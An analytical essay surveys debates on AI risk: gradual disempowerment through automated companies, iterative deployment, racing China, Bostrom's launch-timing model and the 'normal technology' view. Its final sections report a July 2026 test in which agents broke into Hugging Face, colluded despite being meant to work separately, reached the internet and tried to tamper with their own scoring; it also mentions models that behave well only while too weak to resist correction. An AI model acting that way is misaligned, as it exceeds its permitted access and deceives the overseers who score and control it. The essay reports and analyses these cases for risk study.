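In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify society-wide harms from AI by who is responsible. If a single company, army or movement created the technology, they further classify the harm by what its creators expected and intended. The effects may have been bigger or worse than the creators expected. The creators may also have knowingly accepted the harm as a side effect, or wanted it, as criminals or as agents of a state. If no single group created the technology, Critch and Russell call this diffusion of responsibility.

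Grey and Segerie's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. They point out that the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work well in such cases. The crash shows that many separate systems can do serious damage together, but it was temporary because people stepped in and reversed it.

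Their production web story describes a case that people can't reverse. Critch told earlier versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). One way to picture it is from the viewpoint of a cement company's competent, decent directors.

In one story, a company buys software that recommends better business decisions, and profits rise. The software is good enough to manage the staff directly, so most of the managers leave with generous severance pay. A sensible director would see nothing wrong with this. The average quality of life improves in almost every country.

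Competitors automate as well. Companies that keep human workers can't match their prices and eventually fail. The directors may dislike the trend by now, but refusing to follow it would bankrupt the company without slowing anyone else down. The company's software also starts to favour automated suppliers and customers, which makes ordinary business sense because they answer in seconds, while a human purchasing department takes days.

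At some point, automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything, are supplying each other with everything they need. They could carry on without human workers or customers. No company decided to bring this about, and a cement company can't tell from its own accounts that it has happened, because they show only reliable customers who pay on time.

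The directors get their first real warning when auditors can't work out how the companies make so much so cheaply. They begin to wonder whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By then everyone relies on these companies for basic needs. The companies' software learned its goals by imitating successful executives, and nothing in those goals protects farmland or drinking water for people. Shutting down this web of companies could mean decades of hardship and possibly famine, but if it keeps running, it will use up what people need to live.

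Critch's versions differ in their details, but all of them end in extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules must relax them or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. He thinks competition could lead to the same outcome whichever company took each step, so correcting one company or one AI system might not be enough.

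However, all these versions assume that the most efficient company wins fairly quickly. In a review published with Critch's post, a reader objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. A second weakness is that if the software keeps its directors satisfied while working against what they would want if they understood it, then it isn't aligned with them. The story is then partly the familiar one about AI systems with the wrong goals, and a developer might catch the fault. The case for gradual harm is more distinctive when every system does what its user asks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could drift away from human interests even then.

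### Why tests of a model would miss it

The cement company's software could pass every pre-release evaluation. It follows instructions, gives managers accurate information, accepts shutdown and refuses to help criminals. Companies buy it because it lowers the cost of making cement. Whether it contributes to a disaster depends on how many other companies use similar software, whom they trade with, and whether people have other sources of income and power. Testing the model alone can't show this, because the same model might be harmless if ten companies used it and dangerous if every company did.

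Critch and Russell compare this to lead in food. The amount in a single meal may be too small to notice, but it builds up in the body and damages the mind. Regulators can still protect people by testing individual foods, because scientists know how much lead does harm. But nobody knows how much delegation to AI a society can tolerate, so regulators have no equivalent limit to test a model against.

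For this reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) assigns much of the responsibility for managing gradual loss of control to those downstream of the developer who integrate AI into society and make sure that people's needs are met. A developer could still learn some things from its customers, such as how often they let agents spend money without approval, but it would see only its own part of the market.

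Slower development would also help less against gradual harm than it might against a sudden catastrophe. Legislators would have more time to react, and people would have more time to learn the dangers of, say, AI companions and propaganda. But companies would still have an incentive to replace staff, since one that would save money by automating its accounts department would do so whether the software arrived this year or in ten years.

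### Objections and replies

People would still own the companies and elect the governments, and neither power depends on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Defenders of the argument can answer that Norway still taxes its workers, and that pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, which is very different from humanity losing control. The objection is strongest in established democracies and much weaker for people who own no shares and can't vote in a fair election.

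Another objection is that automation has generally made people richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. An AI system that could do both might take any new jobs as well as the old ones. In their simplified model, wages first rise, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. The early rise is plausible because cheap machine labour makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The collapse depends on machines being able to do nearly all of those tasks too. If people remained essential to even a modest range of valuable work, they could keep their wages and bargaining power.

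Competition might also be too weak to squeeze people out. Suppose that companies grow in proportion to what they reinvest. One group reinvests everything. Another starts at the same size but spends a share c of its income on keeping people safe and comfortable. When the first group has grown by a factor of G, the second has grown by G^(1−c), so its size relative to the first is

G^(1−c) / G = G^(−c).

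If c is 5% and the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the generous group is still 63% as large. A very rich economy could probably feed and house everyone for less than 5% of its income. Keeping people in charge might cost far more, because a company that waits for human decisions can act only as fast as people make them. If that cost half of what the company could otherwise reinvest, it would be only 1% as large as the first group after the same growth. So competition gives much more reason to fear that people will lose control than that they will starve, although people without control would depend on someone else's generosity.

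Another objection is that an aligned AI system would probably warn its user about all this. Governments with honest AI advisers could agree on limits, and they have restrained companies for much smaller reasons than human survival. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, since any country that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. The cement company's directors had the same difficulty. But the objection considerably weakens the stories that end in extinction, because every major government would have to receive clear warnings and still fail to act in time. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which everyone is prosperous and even an honest adviser might not see a disaster to report.

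Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that technology pushes society along without meaningful opposition. He complains that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would limit the harm, such as organised resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who fear becoming powerless could resist while employers still need them. Jedlička doesn't find this very comforting, because he thinks the conflict could be more disruptive than the technology.

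He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, protests and regulation and explain how automation could weaken them. But he is right that timing matters. They show why resistance might fail late in the process, but say less about why people would wait that long to resist.

### What would count as evidence

Almost any economic news is consistent with the argument. Falling wages would support it, but rising wages would fit the early part of the wage model, and Kulveit and colleagues say that prosperity could mask the loss of power. Kasirzadeh responds to the complaint that accumulative risks are too complex to track by calling for better monitoring and simulations. These would help only if researchers said beforehand which results would prove them wrong.

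Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They set no thresholds for these. The table combines some of their measures with others that follow from the argument.

| Trend | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence against it |
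|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of the American economy | Falls far below 60% and keeps falling as AI spreads | Stays near 60% even after companies automate much of today's office work |
| Companies that keep people in charge of major decisions | Lose ground in most industries | Do about as well as their competitors |
| Unsupervised spending by AI systems | Grows quickly and goes mostly to other automated companies | Stays small, or mainly pays for things people want |
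| Voters' influence on policy | Weakens as governments rely less on taxing wages | Holds up despite the change in revenue |
| Attempts to give work back to people | Fail because nobody can do the work any more | Succeed at a tolerable cost |

A fall in labour's share of income would prove little by itself, because people might still receive the money as shareholders. It would be much more worrying if voters lost influence at the same time, since the argument depends on one loss leading to the next.

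Attempts to give work back to people are probably the best early test of this argument. It would be weaker if a bank removed a faulty AI system and its staff took over within a week, and stronger if the bank found that nobody remembered how to approve a loan. Even then, a bank that could train new staff in five years would have lost control only temporarily. The argument for an existential catastrophe also needs a reason why control could never be regained.

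## The case for developing quickly and learning from use

Many people who build or finance frontier models make two arguments for moving quickly. The first is that AI is dangerous, but somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does, so careful companies should be among the leaders and release their models in small steps. The second is that delay is itself dangerous, because people die waiting for cures and rival countries may take the lead.

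Dario Amodei relies mainly on the first argument, though he also fears that authoritarian states could take the lead in AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, relies on the second. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), he argues that AI won't destroy the world and may even save it.

### Releasing in small steps

OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. If so, people would learn little about human-level AI from ordinary use of weaker systems, and it made sense to treat those systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld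 its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

Releasing a model can reveal rare faults that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a released model that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. The public also learns from using released models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people and governments work out what they want from AI while the stakes are still fairly low.

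Holding models back can also make the jump in capability larger when they are released. If a developer kept improving its models but released nothing for two years, the public would face two years of progress at once. A pause in training could have a similar effect. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, which would allow an explosive advance when it ended. Researchers call this buildup of unused improvements an overhang. If the effective computing power that a fixed budget buys tripled each year, developers who resumed after three years could use 27 times as much for the same money.

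That jump could be smaller if governments let developers resume in stages. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve AI chips during the pause if nobody could train larger models on them. A developer that advances quickly in private but rarely releases anything creates the same kind of jump, so the argument also counts against secrecy.

Small steps don't help society adapt if they come too quickly. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in three years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Laws might then be several steps behind AI, even though people had seen each step.

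Even at a slower pace, companies can learn from iterative deployment only about failures that people can see and survive, so they would get no warning of a model that behaves well only while it is too weak to resist correction. A long safe record also does not rule out a large risk. If every release had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still have a 12% chance of making twenty releases without one. The next model might also be more dangerous than any of the previous twenty.

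OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive, and says it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or release only things made with the model's help. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it describes the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as potentially catastrophic. It also thinks that studying real systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

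The dispute is about what to do before such evidence arrives. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI's best answer is that they may never learn how from theory alone. This is a good reason to build and study models, but a weaker reason to release them, since researchers can do much of that work in a closed laboratory.

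Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, doubts the company's account of its own history. He argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports. He is more worried about the burden of proof, because he thinks OpenAI's new position subtly favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). A developer can release in stages and still demand good evidence of safety before each stage. With GPT-2, for example, this made sense because OpenAI could publish the larger versions later but could not take them back once they were out.

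### Careful companies at the frontier

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Amodei calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability a recipe for existential danger. He rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone, but thinks the risk is real. He runs a company that builds such systems because he considers stopping the technology "fundamentally untenable". The basic recipe is simple, he argues, so if one company refused to follow it, others would get there nearly as fast. (He has since called for slower development.)

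*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its position as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. A company with a frontier model can study dangers that weaker models don't have and publish what it finds. Other companies can also adopt its methods, as Amodei says they have with parts of Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. A leading developer also has more influence over lawmakers, and Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety practices.

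However, a company that joins the race can push its competitors to move faster. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful system can cause a catastrophe. If a careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, and its system would be half as risky as a competitor's, its entry cuts the total risk by a sixth, provided nothing else changes. But if the extra competition raises the risk from every developer by more than 20%, its entry increases the total risk.

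Amodei accepts that any developer can cause the catastrophe. If so, the bet looks worse, because a careful company also has to improve its competitors' behaviour, through its research or through laws that bind them. Frazier also notes that Amodei has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which doesn't refute Amodei's argument but is a good reason for others to check it.

Amodei's position on laws has changed as the evidence has grown. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so early rules could easily have targeted the wrong things. In Anthropic's own voluntary policies, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. He therefore favoured disclosure first and stricter rules later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says the risks are now clear enough to require outside testing, as with aircraft,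 and to let the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

Developing quickly and learning from use worked tolerably well for cybersecurity, where models showed alarming abilities before anyone used them to cause a catastrophe. It would work badly if the first clear evidence of a danger were a catastrophe.

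### The price of delay

Andreessen has said that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). He means deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes and pandemics. Amodei also expects AI's greatest humanitarian benefits to come from medicine. If they are right, slowing AI development would lead to deaths too, though no one could identify which people faster development would have saved.

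How much safety would a delay have to buy to be worth those lives? Let D be the number of deaths each year, f the share that AI would prevent, N the world's population, and Δ the amount by which a year's delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

Δ × N > f × D, or equivalently Δ > fD / N.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 10% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. That is about 0.07% of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points, for example from 2% to 1.93%.

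Whether a year's delay saves lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a year of extra work removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk starts at 5%, it falls by half a percentage point, which saves 41 million lives on average, nearly seven times the 6 million lost to the delay. If it starts at 0.1%, the delay saves only 820,000 lives, and 6 million are still lost. At a starting risk of about 0.7%, the delay saves as many lives as it loses. But if the year doesn't reduce the risk at all, perhaps because less careful developers use it to catch up, the delay leads to more deaths however high the risk is.

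The sum leaves out a great deal:

- It ignores everyone who would have been born later. Anyone who gives their lives much weight should accept a far longer delay for the same cut in risk.
- It treats all deaths alike. If the people saved by medicine gained 10 years each on average, while extinction cost everyone 40, the break-even point would fall to less than 0.02 percentage points.
- It assumes that AI's arrival date determines when patients benefit. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, as Amodei notes, so if regulators are the bottleneck, getting AI a year earlier may save far fewer people.
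- It omits everything AI might do besides preventing ordinary deaths, such as making people richer, reducing other threats to humanity, or causing a catastrophe that kills millions but leaves survivors.

Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence, reaches a conclusion much more favourable to speed because he assumes a much larger benefit. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that everyone dies at launch, launching increases life expectancy when

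(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work gradually reduces the risk, and finds that the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If t comes out negative, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

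| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The first column shows that launching immediately is the best choice in the model even with a 50% chance that launching kills everyone, if safety progress is very slow, because waiting would lose more life than it saved. Few people would accept that conclusion, partly because most care whether humanity continues after they die. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

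The model also overstates how many people would miss the benefits during a wait of a year or two. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The real number is lower because deaths are concentrated among the old.

Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse an operation. A company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for billions of people who might prefer to wait. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, but no launch date could suit everyone.

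Bostrom's more detailed models favour a pause once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence. They can then test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with safety work, so a short wait at that stage could improve safety much more than the same wait earlier. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the best pause is often a few months or a few years. He stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It supports fast development more than fast release, though a front-runner with a lead of only a few months might be overtaken if it waited.

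### The race with China

In June 2023 Andreessen called for American and Western AI to achieve global dominance over China, and summed up his aim as "We win, they lose", according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023). In its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, the Trump administration likewise called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. Even so, the administration has not ruled out all oversight. Amodei welcomed one of its later executive orders as a small step towards a greater role for government.

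Amodei fears that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and that a dictatorship with the best AI could make its rule permanent. But his conclusion differs from Andreessen's. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and then to use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

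A Chinese official could make Andreessen's argument with the countries reversed. Each government would then speed up because it feared the other, and in doing so would confirm the other's fear. Even Amodei's milder plan could have this effect, because a rival may see an attempt to slow its progress as part of a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows how one country fares under that view and under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised one. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

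| | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

They assign a lower value to a race between the two countries because it makes war and other catastrophes more likely and leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability. They also assign a lower value to racing alone because a small lead may not let a country dominate its rivals, who could steal the leading model, copy its methods or sabotage the project.

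On these revised numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if the rival races. Even a small chance that the rival will race therefore favours racing, unless restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival will race with probability a if this country races, and with probability b if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2a on average and restraint is worth 3 − 3b, so restraint is better only if b is less than two-thirds of a. For example, if the rival has a 90% chance of racing when this country races, restraint is better only if it brings that chance below 60%.

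Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint could achieve this, because racing helps convince a rival that it must race too. They cite 2025 research that found no good evidence that China was in an all-out race. They also argue that cooperation would bring its own benefits, which would make restraint worthwhile more often. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

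Amodei answers that restraint wouldn't change what authoritarian countries do. AI offers them enormous wealth and military power, and he sees no meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that inspections and penalties could make cheating less attractive. Amodei's objection is strongest against a permanent ban, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country train dangerous models without huge data centres. It is weaker against the sort of short pause Bostrom describes, in which both countries suspend their largest training runs and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

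## The case that AI will spread slowly and its risks are manageable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think powerful AI will take decades to change the world. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly enough for people to adapt. Most people who argue about whether to race or pause assume that powerful AI would change the world within a few years of its invention.

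They don't use "normal" to mean minor. In his 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objects that anything on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. But he also recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Narayanan replies that existential threats are a valid concern. He expects large effects, good or bad, to take decades because so many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a changed world.

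Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" as a description of AI, a prediction and a piece of advice. They advise treating AI as a tool that people can control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They call the prediction their median outcome but put no probabilities on it, because they distrust numerical estimates of AI risks. But even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong precautions, so their argument that the risks are manageable depends heavily on their claims about control and resilience.

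### From an invention to an economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, in which people and companies decide to use them. For example, a code editor with AI built in is a product of innovation, and someone who uses it to make a simple app is an early adopter. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, add adaptation, in which people change how they live and work to suit the technology.

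Adaptation can take the longest. When factory owners first switched to electric motors, they put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

Suppose a method takes two years to develop, products take another three, and adoption and adaptation take 20. If AI made the first two stages instantaneous, the whole process would still take 20 years, down from 25. This is why neither faster nor slower progress in the laboratory settles whether the theory that AI will spread slowly is right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, found it strange that readers became more receptive to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5.

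Narayanan and Kapoor think test scores mislead people about the later stages. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well. Much of a lawyer's real work is harder to test.

The weak point in this argument is its 20-year timescale. Owners had to redesign their factories to make good use of electric motors, and the motors couldn't help with that work. An AI agent that uses a computer the way an office worker does may need little redesign, and it could help with its own installation. Licences, lawsuits and habit would still slow adoption, though much less in a software company than in a hospital.

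### Where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in safety-critical work, where organisations and regulators may adopt AI decades after it can technically do the job. One reason is that rare failures take a long time to rule out. Suppose a hospital wants to show that an AI system for setting drug doses makes a fatal mistake less than once in 10,000 patients. Even if the system never makes one, the hospital needs about 30,000 patients to be 95% confident, which takes ten years at 3,000 patients a year. Hospitals can pool their results, but they may have to start again when there is a new version of the model.

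The public can also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compare accidents with AI products to accidents at nuclear power stations. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where accidents harmed people nearby and provoked a backlash in many countries. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw much talk of an American race with China to build models, but no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly.

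They leave military AI out of this comparison. That is a large exception, because an army that fears a rival may accept failures that no hospital would, and much of what it does is secret.

### Power and intelligence

People today have much the same brains as the ancient Romans, but they can fly across oceans and cure infections because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the focus should be on power, the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. A brilliant system with no money, machines or permissions can do very little. They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI, and they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

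They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They prefer methods such as giving each system only the access its task requires. They don't want a person to have to approve every decision, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation, and the person would soon approve everything without checking.

The comparison between AI and people with AI works only while the people add something. A strong chess program gains little from a human partner, and in a fast cyberattack a human partner might only slow it down. Lack of resources is also a weaker barrier inside a computer network than outside it. An AI system can sometimes get a password through skill alone, but it would need more than reasoning to acquire a steelworks. The argument from power is therefore quite strong against scenarios in which AI quickly takes over the physical world, but much weaker against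 cyberattacks.

### Resilience or restriction

Some people who fear misuse want to keep the most capable models in a few trusted hands, a policy called nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society harder to hurt and quicker to recover, no matter who has the models. They doubt that developers can build safety into the model. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they compare a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may not be able to tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster.

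*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Suppose a ban on publishing dangerous models stops 95% of would-be attackers. Five ordinary defences that each stop half of them, such as checks on orders for DNA, would together stop about 97% if they failed independently. If one of the five failed, the rest would still stop about 94%, whereas the ban would stop nobody if somebody leaked the model. Real defences would do worse, because a single clever virus might get past several of them for the same reason.

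The essay also objects to extraordinary restrictions on principle. According to Downes, a blogger who mostly disagrees with the essay, its objections are that such restrictions respond to harms that are only anticipated, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. The first objection is weak if the first demonstration of harm could itself be a catastrophe. The other two are stronger, especially since restrictions could also make a coup easier.

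Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, favours resilience without being optimistic. She accepts that misuse could kill thousands or even millions of people, but thinks strict nonproliferation would be ineffective and would damage freedom. AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the best models by only months on cyber tasks supports her doubts about its effectiveness. Even so, a few months could be valuable if governments used them to stockpile masks or repair hospital software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that governments may be forced into harsher and less effective measures if they don't invest heavily in resilience.

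### LeCun's doubts about the technology

Yann LeCun is sceptical of the technology itself. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both fear a catastrophe. In 2024 he said that AI was far from matching a house cat. According to *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, an account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he thought cats had a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, while frontier models had none of these. He has since founded AMI Labs to build world models, which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

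LeCun's claim about reasoning and planning has held up poorly. A model that completes a 32-step attack on a simulated network is planning in any sense that matters to the defender. He could still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, since success with software is little evidence that a model understands a kitchen or a factory floor. But a system without human-level intelligence could still be dangerous if it were good enough at a few harmful tasks.

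LeCun also rejects the idea that AI could improve itself explosively and then take over. In Business Today's *'Completely ridiculous'* (2023), he argues that no real process stays exponential for long, and that a system would want to dominate people only if somebody built it to. He adds that the people who most want power are not the most intelligent.

Exponential growth always ends, but not necessarily before AI becomes dangerous. The argument about domination works well against the film scenario of machines that hate people, but less well against the worry that a system might seize money or computers simply because they help with its task.

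### Distraction and capture

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They also argue that such talk helps large companies write the rules. A company that says its product might end the world makes the product sound powerful and itself sound like the expert legislators should consult.

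LeCun shares the second concern, regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he worries about this more than about extinction. For example, if every developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it.

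This is a good reason to exempt small developers from costly rules, or to have governments pay for the audits, but it doesn't suggest that the danger is unreal, because a warning can be both true and profitable. LeCun himself calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which makes it harder to believe that companies issue them mainly for gain. Motives can also be questioned on the other side. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

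The charge of distraction rests partly on legislators' limited time, since a hearing about extinction can displace one about biased hiring software. But some measures help with both, such as letting outsiders inspect models and making companies liable for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism doesn't excuse inaction on present harms either. Their argument doesn't extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs, as noted in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews.

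### What the adoption figures measure

The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, as measured by one question in a Census Bureau survey. Meanwhile, ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide.

People who expect rapid change point out that few products have ever reached as many people as ChatGPT has in about four years, while those who expect slow change note that nearly four in five firms surveyed still said they don't use AI. Both groups can be right, because the figures measure different things and neither shows how much each person or firm uses AI. ChatGPT's weekly users include both someone who asks it for a recipe every Sunday and a programmer who relies on it all day. A firm that says it uses AI may have reorganised its work or may only be using it to write advertisements.

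New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If s is the share of firms that have adopted AI, the usual version of the curve is

s / (1 − s) = A · e^(kt),

where t is time and A and k are constants. Fitted to the two Census figures, it has half of firms using AI around the end of 2029 and 90% in 2035. Two rounded survey results are a thin basis for a forecast, and adaptation would take longer than adoption. Still, the curve suggests that AI could reach most firms well within the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor allow for its full effects.

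### Harm that needs no customers

AI could cause a disaster before firms adopt it. In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, with no regulator or cautious customer in a position to stop them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of their tasks were practically impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and got onto the internet. Some also tried to interfere with their own scoring.

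Criminals don't wait for regulators' approval to use AI, and slow adoption by their targets could help them. A hospital that takes years to approve an AI system for diagnosis may also take years to approve one that finds security flaws in its network. If firms adopted AI defences at the rate the Census figures imply, half would still have none in late 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case never depended on slow adoption alone. Their May 2026 essay separates their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse, which depends on resilience. They name the journalist Derek Thompson as one of many readers who find their framework useful for economics but unconvincing on safety. Thompson writes that self-improving AI would have no precedent, since cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he published shortly before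 the public learned of the July attack, Narayanan (2026) grants that self-improvement could break the framework, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### After the summer of 2026

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (September 2026) acknowledged three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also understated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. These are serious errors for a theory that AI's risks are manageable, and the one about precautions supports the claim that developers misjudge their own models.

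Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents mainly as security failures. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research, better tools and changes inside companies. This is compatible with their 2025 position that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs, but it is much less reassuring. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they call for urgent action in case AI gives cyberattackers an advantage over defenders.

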